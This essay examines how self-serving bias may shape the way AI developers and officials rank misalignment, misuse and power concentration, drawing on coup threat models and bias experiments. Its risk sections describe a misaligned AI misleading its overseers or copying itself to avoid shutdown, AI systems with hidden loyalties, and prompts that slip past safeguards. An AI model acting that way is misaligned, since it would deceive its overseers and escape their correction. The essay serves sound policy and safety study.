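# Self-serving bias when AI developers and governments weigh the risk of concentrated power

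## Three AI risks and the conflict between their remedies

Self-serving bias is a sincere error of judgment that favors conclusions benefiting the person judging. In AI policy, the worry is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and the governments that regulate them and buy from them. Both help decide how much weight to give three dangers. AI systems might escape human control (misalignment), criminals or terrorists might use AI to do serious harm (misuse), and a few people, companies or states might use AI to gain a degree of control that nobody else can check or reverse (power concentration). Developers and governments would be among those few. An executive or a minister could therefore sincerely come to find misalignment and misuse more pressing than power concentration, which is a reason to take some AI out of their hands. The other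 two dangers are reasons to leave AI with careful people, and they would count themselves among them.

This matters mainly because, although some precautions deal with all three dangers, several of the most important do not, and whoever decides on those has to rank the dangers.

### The three risks

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the usual argument for why misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be dangerous. AGI is a hypothetical AI that outdoes people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Power, resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek them. Suppose training leaves a company's research system with the goal of maximising some measure of output, with no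 limit in time or space. Shutting the system down would end the output. A system that can plan will work this out, and a capable enough one will mislead its overseers or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being shut down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems with limited goals, or systems that run on a bundle of learned habits, may be less inclined to behave this way.

In the standard misuse scenario, someone with no laboratory training uses a cleverly worded prompt to get around a model's safeguards, and the model guides them toward a dangerous pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The evidence had shifted by then. Hellrigel-Holderbaum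 and Dung cite two earlier studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack, and newer tests by two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that point the other way.

Power can become concentrated without anyone breaking into anything. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges all national AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex's combined firm 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models forecast collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control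 outright but don't need to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the risk of concentrated power more broadly, to include the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. Under the narrower definition, wealth counts only when it buys control that others can no longer check.

The third risk, concentrated power, doesn't fit neatly into the official classifications. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they give loss of control and biological weapons their own sections. Power concentration has no section, although Hadshar and another specialist in the subject, Tom Davidson, were among the writers. The omission may only reflect the decision to narrow the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung criticize the wider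 field for its habit of dividing risks into accidents and misuse, which leaves out risks that arise from the structure of society.

### How AI could make a coup possible

The most detailed account of power concentration is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy. It covers the most abrupt form, the AI-enabled coup, which it defines as a seizure of state power by a small group, or even one person, who uses AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup once needed.

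The need for other people's cooperation has been a real obstacle to seizing power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state who took office lawfully removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. In a military coup, a tenth of the forces may be enough if the rest stay passive, so the plotters try to seize the radio station and convince most of the army that the matter is settled. Afterwards they still need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of people who withhold their support.

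Forethought identifies three factors that raise the risk. The first is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order, but AI systems that replace them may be unable to. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. Specifying this correctly is also hard, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal.

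The second factor is hidden loyalties. An AI system could appear to serve the institution that uses it while secretly serving someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive of an AI project. They expect such deception, which in 2025 would have been crude and hard to keep from colleagues, to become more sophisticated and easier to hide as AI takes over AI development. Outside auditors may lack the access, or capable enough AI systems, to find what the developer's own systems have hidden.

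The third factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities such as strategic planning, weapons design or cyberattack. Forethought expects fewer projects at the frontier, because costs rise and governments may centralise development, and it expects fewer people within each project to have full access. Precautions against misuse increase the coup risk here, because developers will withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public and often from their own staff. A chief executive can ask for an exemption for the sake of productivity, or a head of state for national security, and few people are in a position to refuse either.

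The report names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. All three factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. The danger would remain even if alignment succeeded, because developers who can align a system with human wishes can align it with one person's wishes. If alignment fails and developers don't notice, a plotter might win with the help of systems that later seize power for themselves.

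How the blame divides among these people is debatable, but a later estimate puts governments first. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026, a pseudonym) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. These numbers come from gut estimates, some of them run through a simple model, so the ranking deserves more attention than the percentages. The ranking implies that scrutinizing only companies would miss most of the risk.

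### Remedies that pull against each other

The simplest defence against misuse is to restrict a dangerous capability to a few people, or even to one actor, so that terrorists cannot get it. Forethought treats coups and proliferation as risks that both depend on who gets access, and it advises most strongly against giving access to one actor alone. Denying access to everyone is safe only if nobody can bypass the restriction, because a single person who did would have sole access. The remaining option is for several parties with different interests to share access and monitor one another.

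Merging projects raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Competing companies may skimp on safety to stay ahead, and a single project would have no domestic rival to race. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole developer would feel less of this pressure and that catastrophic misuse would be less likely if only one actor held the dangerous capabilities. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions the benefits of merging. Centralising might provoke China to speed up and to try harder to steal the model. Competing companies also have some reason to expose one another's failures, which a monopoly would not have. A government could build checks and balances into the single project, but they would depend on policy rather than commercial survival, so they would be easier to abandon. The note tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than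 good because it would concentrate power, and it warns against being very confident of the opposite.

Open weights work in the other direction, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download, run and modify it. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on such models, credits them with broadening access and enabling new research, but nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that publication gives more people the chance to misuse a model and makes it harder to ensure that they deploy it in an aligned form. They add that it helps independent safety researchers who lack money and counters a concentration of power that would itself invite abuse. It equalises power only partly, though, because someone with far more computing power can run far more copies of the same model. So neither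 policy determines the outcome by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI might cause a catastrophe, argues that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration should explain why the available means of correction would fail.

The least obvious conflict lies within alignment research. Training a system to do what its controllers want makes it less likely to act on its own, but also gives them a more obedient tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first present this as a dilemma in which misaligned AGI could take over, while aligned AGI could help whoever directs it take over. They class the second outcome as misuse, a term they apply to designers and governments as well as outsiders. Much of what they call misuse catastrophe is therefore concentration of power.

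They then argue that the dilemma does not follow from the definition of alignment. If a system serves only one group's goals, members of that group can use it against everyone else, whose aims it gives no weight. But if the group includes every being with a moral claim, nobody is left outside it, and the argument from definition fails. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some degree of it might prevent an AI takeover without making the system a reliable tool for a human takeover. Whether reducing one risk increases the other is therefore an empirical question that has to be answered for each technique.

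The two philosophers think a tradeoff is likely with current alignment techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences guide its further training. Another is representation engineering, which directly alters the model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest. Either technique can also push a model the opposite way. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to trick it with a hostile prompt, but retraining it requires deeper access, and only the developer can alter its internal activity unless the weights are public or stolen. The developer therefore has the most power to redirect an aligned system.

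Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a mechanism but don't estimate the size of its effect. They examined only a few techniques, call the matter necessarily speculative, and add that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse somewhat easier. They see more promise in work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs without giving anyone finer control over its goals. Conflicts also arise among people who all call their work alignment. Researchers who fear harm from incompetent systems want more competent ones, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that colleagues who fear a takeover may object to making systems more competent.

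### Measures that lower all three risks

Some precautions don't require trading one risk against another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call them uniform improvements and list less racing between firms or states, mandatory risk assessments by third parties with full access, clear liability for harm, and rules that make companies check who their customers are. Their list was meant for misalignment and misuse, and some of its items help less against concentrated power. Customer checks, for example, can stop a terrorist but do little to constrain the company's own chief executive. Outside assessments address more of the risks if they include a search for hidden objectives, which may find goals that someone planted as well as goals that arose by accident. Assessors can test the safeguards against misuse at the same time. Strong information security may be the clearest example of a precaution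 that helps against all three risks, provided that it also binds senior executives. It hinders thieves who want the weights, insiders who want to tamper with a model, and a misaligned system that tries to copy itself out.

Slowing the race gives people more time to work on every risk, but it can also preserve the current ranking of AI companies. In September 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' warning that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up.

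Choosing well among these measures requires knowing how dangerous a capability is, how well its safeguards hold and how far ahead the leading project is. Developers know most about all of this. They use new models internally for months before release, and in April 2025, according to Forethought, no rule required them to disclose publicly what those models could do. A single government project would be even harder for outsiders to assess. 80,000 Hours expects people who seek power to obscure such facts, but also notes that most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration, since a rival might come out on top. They have much less reason to fear concentration in their own hands, however, and those running AI projects have the best information about the tradeoff and would hold the power if they judged AI too dangerous to share.

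## How self-serving bias differs from lying, selection and honest disagreement

Suppose the head of an AI company says that misalignment is the most urgent of the three risks, and that the safest course is for the company to keep its best models to itself. That position benefits the executive, so outsiders will suspect bias. But the executive may be lying, may have started the company because they already held this view, may know something that outsiders don't, or may simply be right. The position alone doesn't show which explanation is true, and a remedy for one can be useless against the others.

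Self-serving bias is an error in how a person weighs evidence, so their conclusion may still be true. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, likewise treats bias as a tendency that creates a real risk of error but does not guarantee it. An executive may be swayed by the prospect of money, power or the respect of colleagues, or by the wish to believe that their life's work is doing good.

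### How people reason toward the answer they want

Much of this bias comes from motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods of reasoning that seem most appropriate, while those with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it.

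In Kunda's account, the wish affects belief largely through memory. Someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than past failures, and may come up with a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they don't notice that they also know of evidence for the opposite conclusion, or that they would have recalled it instead if they had wished for something different.

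People can't believe whatever they like, though. Kunda argues that they try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they draw the welcome conclusion only if they can find the evidence for it. An executive who has just watched the company's model delete a customer's database will probably accept that it malfunctioned. But hardly any evidence bears directly on whether the company would abuse a decisive lead over its rivals ten years from now, so there are respectable arguments for several answers, and Kunda's limit rules out few of them. A careful, well-argued case also doesn't clear its author of bias, since people reach welcome beliefs by building such cases.

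Another psychologist, Thomas Gilovich, described the difference in 1991 as one between two questions. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, explain that people who meet a welcome claim ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?" They usually can, because almost anything has some support. When the claim is unwelcome they ask "Must I believe this?", and they can usually avoid it because almost any evidence can be criticised. Edge's short essay *Motivated Reasoning* gives an example from its author's own life. He drinks coffee, welcomes any study that finds caffeine healthy, and searches the unfavourable ones for small samples and obscure journals.

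An AI executive might do the same by accepting a speculative account of how a misaligned system could seize power, but asking for a historical precedent when told how the company's own leaders could. That double standard would be the sign of bias, but the extra scrutiny of unwelcome claims can be useful. In an experiment by Dawson and her co-authors, people threatened by a rule were over four times as likely as others to choose the test that could refute it. An interested party may therefore be good at finding real flaws in unwelcome arguments, and its objections should be considered.

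It is less certain how much of this the wish itself causes. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions without wanting them to be true, because past experience made those conclusions more plausible. An executive who has spent years among conscientious colleagues will expect them to behave well. Kunda thought the evidence favoured a role for motives but called the case for her mechanism "by no means ironclad". She also raised the possibility that a motive only determines which question people ask, and that ordinary habits of thought then lead them to the flattering answer. Someone who asks "Are we the responsible ones?" will look for signs of responsibility, because people generally search for evidence that fits the idea they are testing.

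### Four explanations that resemble bias

**Strategic misstatement** differs from bias because the person doesn't believe what they say. Someone who publicly plays down the danger of concentrated power but privately thinks it serious will tend to say different things to different audiences and make plans that fit the private view. Access to internal records can expose this, and penalties for false statements or protection for whistleblowers can deter it. These measures do much less about bias, because a biased executive's private notes would match their public statements. A company's heavy spending on what it says it believes is evidence of sincerity, but it does little to show whether the belief comes from bias or sound judgment.

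**Selection effects** can give a whole group a convenient belief even if no member reasons badly. People who think building powerful AI is reckless seldom found or join companies that build it. Most of those who do join think the work is justified, and many would think so without the salary. In Ballantyne's courtroom example, a juror who knows that a lawyer went looking for favourable experts can discount their testimony without supposing that any of them is biased.

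Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a related effect mathematically. Several people who care only about the common good can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing research that might help both vaccine makers and terrorists. Each person estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is positive.

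Let the true value be $V$, which is negative here, and let each person's estimate be $V$ plus an independent random error. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. One person refrains with probability $F(-V)$, and all $N$ of them refrain with probability $F(-V)^N$. The probability that at least one person acts is therefore

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N.$$

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each person acts if their own estimate of it is positive. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one person alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. This effect, called the unilateralist's curse, requires no selfishness or biased estimates, because the most favourable estimate decides whether anyone acts.

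If any of several laboratories could build a dangerous AI system, the one that goes ahead will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. Its leaders will seem biased by self-interest, even if the laboratories' estimates are correct on average.

The unilateralist's curse can be lifted without removing bias. A group could do this by letting its tallest member decide, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because one person's random error is as likely to favour restraint as action. But that member's biases would remain. A majority vote can reduce both problems if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. The heads of AI companies have similar stakes, so a vote among them could preserve a bias they share. It would also leave out anyone who could have built the technology but decided against it, which might tilt the result toward going ahead.

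A selection effect doesn't show that the resulting action was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, emphasises the paper's concession that history does not clearly favour restraint. A good deal of progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had other, stronger pressures toward conformity.

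**Private knowledge** is harder to separate from bias, because the people with the largest stake often know the most. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) imagines King Edward and a Jew debating whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more at stake, but it would be perverse to discount his opinion for that reason. The post offers no clear principle for deciding when a stake makes someone less trustworthy and when it makes them better informed, and suggests that most people choose whichever answer helps their side.

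Leaders of AI companies know their own test results, and they know their intentions better than any outsider can, but this doesn't mean they can see their own biases. The psychologist Emily Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, reviewed evidence that people look inward, find no bad motive, and conclude that they are unbiased, although bias mostly operates outside awareness. A chief executive who says they don't want to rule may be telling the truth. Their sincerity is some evidence about what they will do next year, but very little about whether they have underrated the danger of concentrated power, and none about their successor.

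If a company disagrees with outsiders because it has private knowledge, outsiders who receive the same information should come to agree with it. The company can publish the information or show it to reviewers who promise confidentiality. A leader can't show outsiders their intentions in the same way, so the nearest substitute is a commitment that would still bind the leader if they changed their mind.

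**A correct belief can also be convenient.** A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation is usually right to remove a burst appendix. Sometimes the belief comes first and leads to the financial interest. A student with no money might conclude that careful people should build AI before careless ones do, found a company for that reason, and grow rich. If the belief is sound, disinterested people who examine the same evidence should tend to share it, and the founder should still hold it after giving up the shares. Discounting a sound belief because it is convenient adds an error.

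People with no personal stake also disagree on many questions about AI. They may interpret limited evidence differently, or some may fear the loss of political freedom more than others do. An executive who takes one side of such a dispute may have made no mistake.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving bias | Private and public views match, and often shift when the stake shifts | Judgment by people without the stake |
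| Strategic misstatement | Private views or plans contradict public statements | Access to records, penalties, whistleblower protection |
| Selection effect | The view came before the stake, and people who declined to join see things differently | A decision by a wider group |
| Private knowledge | Outsiders who get the same information come to agree | Disclosure or confidential review |
| Correct, convenient belief | Disinterested people with the same evidence tend to agree | No correction |

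One person can fit several rows. Someone might join a company because of a belief, become surer of it as their shares gain value, and then exaggerate it to a parliamentary committee.

### A founder, an official and a researcher

OpenAI's founders are a real example of developers who feared a rival's dictatorship. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this email among others released through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI recalls that two years later the founders realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. By its account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief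 executive.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, objected in an email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". But they worried that Musk would keep absolute control of the company once it made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary".

The founders expressed this fear in private, which suggests it was not only publicity, though an email to a wealthy potential backer is also a sales pitch. Selection probably played a part, because people who trusted Google had less reason to start a competitor. A similar fear led to work on the atomic bomb. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat vowed in 1939 to tell nobody that uranium might yield an immensely powerful explosive. When war came, he feared a German bomb and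 confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. Rotblat had no company that would profit from overestimating the German threat, but he later decided that he had done so and left the Manhattan Project.

Musk knew his intentions in 2017 better than anyone else did, but that doesn't settle the case, because Sutskever and Brockman were worried about his later intentions, which he could only predict. Bias would be easiest to see in a founder who judged a rival by what the rival could do and themselves by what they meant to do. Sutskever and Brockman avoided that double standard by applying to Musk the worry that all of them had about Hassabis. Their argument also served their own interests, since less control for Musk meant more for everyone else, but it may still have been right. The record should be read with some caution, because OpenAI selected part of it and published that part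 during a dispute with Musk.

An official who reads classified reports about foreign AI programmes and terrorist plots, but none about how their own government might abuse AI, will probably rank misuse above concentrated power. The official knows things the public doesn't, but the reports are a skewed sample, and a person with no stake would lean the same way after reading them. The resulting error favours the official's agency, but it doesn't come from motivated reasoning. A briefing on domestic abuse of power would address the cause, while appeals to be more objective would not.

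To find out whether the official's stake also affects their judgment, one would compare them with people who have the same clearance but no position in the agency, such as legislative staff. If these people rank the risks as the official does, the information probably explains the ranking, including any errors in it. The comparison needs more than one such person, since people with equal access can still judge differently. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although Bostrom and colleagues presume that most others with his access thought a leak would do no good.

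A safety researcher who holds company shares has conflicting incentives. The shares give them a reason to play down any danger that would delay the next product, while the job gives them a reason to stress misalignment, because alarm about it brings safety teams money and respect. Both give them a reason to trust their employer with power. Knowing only that the researcher has a conflict of interest therefore isn't enough to predict what they will believe about misalignment, although it does suggest that they will trust the company with power.

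The researcher's earlier writings would help distinguish bias from selection. If the researcher already trusted the company's leaders before applying for the job, the shares didn't create that trust, though they may have sustained it. A change of view soon after the shares became valuable, or soon after a sale, would look more like bias. Selling the shares may not remove the bias, because the researcher's friendships and self-image as one of the responsible people remain. Technical claims are simpler to deal with because other researchers can repeat the experiment, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the person who first ran it.

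### Whether a bias story can fit any view

Developers could gain by raising alarm about AI, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals. They could also gain by reassuring people, since frightened voters demand regulation. If alarm and reassurance both count as signs of bias, nothing a developer says could count as evidence against the accusation. Slate Star Codex uses the example of moon colonies to show that either side of a debate can be suspected of bias. Supporters may have watched too much science fiction or may want contracts for aerospace companies, while opponents may dislike technology or the president who favours the idea.

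This objection defeats the broad claim that developers' interests bias them about "AI risk", but it is weaker against a claim about how they rank particular risks. A company that keeps its model weights secret benefits if the public fears misuse more than concentrated power, and a company that publishes them benefits from the opposite ranking. If these interests shape belief, the two companies should rank the risks differently, and a company that moves from publication to secrecy should start to take misuse more seriously. This pattern would not prove bias, because a company might have chosen secrecy out of an honest fear of misuse, but its absence would count against bias. Researchers would have to check whether the fear or the secrecy came first, and read internal documents to see whether the company believes what it says in public.

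The accusers have interests too. Outsiders stand to lose from concentrated power, so their alarm about it is also convenient, and rival companies gain when a leading developer looks untrustworthy. Pronin gives another reason to distrust accusations of bias, which is that people tend to see bias in those who disagree with them and sometimes overestimate how much self-interest moves others. For example, American students who opposed the invasion of Iraq thought the president was more self-interested than supporters of the invasion did.

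Even a fair charge of bias doesn't refute what the biased person says. Ballantyne borrows the case of a man at a school music contest who says Aksel played best and turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener has reason to give his verdict less weight, but no reason to think that Aksel played badly. In the same way, an executive's motive for exaggerating misalignment doesn't make misalignment less likely than it seemed before the executive spoke. There is a formal treatment of how much to discount a biased person's word. The discount applies to whatever the listener would have to take on trust. If the executive publishes an argument or test results, people can examine those directly, whatever the motive.

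According to Ballantyne, a justified charge of bias needs more support than the fact that somebody benefits. The accuser needs grounds for thinking that the stake tends to distort judgments of this kind and that it applies to this person, and must know of nothing that offsets it. If Aksel's father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, the simple inference would fail. Likewise, an AI executive might have given up voting control or sold their shares, and the accuser would have to consider whether that was enough to offset the stake.

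In an essay that Mooney republished in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan warns that the charge of bias becomes circular when the only evidence is that the belief was useful to the believer. The accuser must also say which goal shaped the belief and how, for example through a selective search for evidence or a harsher standard for unwelcome studies. Money may be the wrong goal to name, since Kahan notes that economic interest poorly explains who believes what about climate change and several other disputes, and loyalty to a group may explain it better.

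Slate Star Codex accepts a charge of bias if it brings surprising information, if someone can quantify the bias, or if a less biased source is available. "AI executives like power" meets none of these conditions. A more useful charge could make a specific prediction, such as that a developer's staff will demand stronger evidence that their own leaders might attempt a coup than that a rival's leaders might. Researchers could test that by giving staff the same scenario with different company names. They would have to decide beforehand which result counts against the charge, and allow for real differences between the companies, such as stronger boards. They could also ask the same staff again after they leave and sell their shares. Comparing current staff with outsiders would be less informative, because people who choose to work at AI companies may have thought differently from the start.

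## What experiments show about stakes, power and judgment

Experimenters can rule out selection effects by assigning stakes at random. If people then come to favour the side they were given, their earlier opinions can't be the reason.

Random assignment also helps detect bias when nobody knows the right answer, as with the odds that an AI company would abuse a decisive lead. Spamann (2020) explains why in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. If two groups have the same information and are randomly assigned a side to represent, a systematic difference between their forecasts means that at least one group is wrong. The difference doesn't show which, and perhaps only one side is biased.

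### One lawsuit read from two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Pairs of public policy and law students played the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. A Texas judge had already read the file and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not learn until the end.

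Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus of one real dollar for coming within $5,000 of it. Each also named the settlement that a neutral person would consider fair. The other side never saw these answers, so nobody could gain by bluffing. The pair then had half an hour to settle, with sealed offers every five minutes and a $5,000 legal fee for each side each time the offers did not produce a settlement. If they did not settle in that time, the judge's award applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

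The experimenters varied when the students learned their roles. Some knew from the start whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Others found out only after they had read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, but only the first group knew their side while reading the evidence.

In the first group, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In the second, the gap was about $7,000, small enough to be chance, and only 6% failed to settle. The same researchers had found before that pairs with larger gaps settled less often, but that might have been because stubborn people both guess high and bargain badly. Randomly varying when roles were assigned rules out that explanation. Autor (2006) adds in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception,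 Advocacy and Bias*, that after allowing for the gap in perceptions, the early assignment of roles no longer seems to matter for settlement. He also gives the researchers' hypothesis that taking in information in a biased way is easier than revising an unbiased estimate already made.

The head of an AI company is in the same position as the first group. Most of the evidence about how dangerous AI is, and about what its developers do with their influence, has appeared since the large companies were founded, so their leaders already had a stake in the conclusions when they read it. A leader would be better placed to judge any evidence they had studied before taking the job.

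The original figures are probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner are generous in still calling the replication a success, which they do because the effect was in the same direction and because students' biased weighing of legal arguments fully accounted for the lower settlement rate. The original students argued face to face, which may have hardened their views more than bargaining by computer did.

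Other samples have shown the same gap in predictions, though the same researchers often collected them. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the accident case to 98 business students whose course grades depended on the outcome. Among the 26 pairs who bargained without an exercise meant to reduce bias, the plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by $21,783, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

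### Lawyers, insurers and auditors

Spamann tested whether lawyers, who learn to argue either side of a question, would do better. In six semesters of a corporate law course at two leading American law schools, 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one for the defendant, and one played a justice. All three then anonymously predicted how the real court would rule. More than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. The justices fell in between.

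In most semesters the students had known their role for at most 40 minutes. In the one semester when they learned it five days ahead, the gap was if anything smaller, though students weren't randomly assigned to semesters. Men and women showed about the same bias and were about equally confident in their predictions. Half of the later students saw a reminder to now answer as neutral observers, which made no detectable difference.

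These students had nothing to gain if the government won, so Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias". He mentions research in which the bias persists after people give up the role, and with it any motive to distort. That fits a different mechanism, in which people who have to argue a case arrange the evidence into a coherent story and then can't easily undo it. In Engel and Glöckner (2012), *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, participants sketched the pleadings in a criminal case as interns for the prosecution or the defence. An offer of 100 euros for accurately predicting the court's ruling did not reduce the bias.

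If this is right, someone could acquire a biased view of AI risk without owning anything that rises in value, and selling shares would not remove the bias. For example, an official who has spent a year defending a military AI programme before a legislature has practised the arguments for trusting it. A salaried policy adviser at an AI company has had similar practice.

Evidence from working lawyers is consistent with this but harder to interpret. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reviews a study of some 2,000 Californian civil trials in which the parties had earlier turned down settlement offers. Plaintiffs did worse at trial than the offer they had refused in 61% of cases, by an average of $43,100. Defendants did so in only 24%, but by an average of $1.14 million. Neither a lawyer's years of experience nor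 the rank of their law school affected the error rate. However, refusing an offer can be a reasonable gamble that fails, and cases in which someone was too optimistic are overrepresented at trial because realistic parties have already settled. Practising lawyers also choose their clients, so they may have favoured a client's side before agreeing to represent it.

A field study of Pennsylvania schools has a similar weakness. Teachers' unions and school boards often bargain by pointing to salaries in comparable districts, and Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report a self-serving bias in these negotiations too. Autor notes that the negotiators may have been making strategic statements, that some third factor may explain the result, and that nobody assigned the negotiators to their sides at random.

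Insurance professionals are one exception. At a conference in Missouri, 49 of them read a short account of a driver who had hit a pedestrian and proposed a fair settlement. The 27 who imagined advising the pedestrian proposed about $64,000 on average, and the 22 who imagined advising the driver proposed about $70,000. Self-serving bias would predict the opposite order, and the difference was well within chance. A bias as large as the one in the early accident experiments would almost certainly have shown up. Perhaps these professionals had learned to value claims soberly. But the account was only a couple of paragraphs long, which left little room for selective reading. They also normally see claims from the defendant's side, so imagining that they were advising the plaintiff may not have changed how they thought.

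An auditor's position is closer to that of an AI developer judging its own safety, because an auditor is supposed to be impartial while depending on a client. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five hypothetical problems that accounting rules didn't settle to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half were asked to imagine working for the company whose accounts they were checking, and half for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

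These auditors' client was imaginary, so their answers couldn't earn them a fee. They also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias". It is therefore striking that the client made any difference, but the evidence is not strong. If the client made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in 27 such experiments.

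The experiment with auditors couldn't show whether they believed their answers. Moore and colleagues tested that in two further experiments with members of the public, mostly in their twenties, recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an agent who gave a public opinion of the company's value. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

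In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the figures were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents were rewarded for accuracy in these private valuations, so any who had only been exaggerating for their clients should have stopped. This is some of the most direct evidence that such judgments are sincere, but the participants were members of the public, not auditors.

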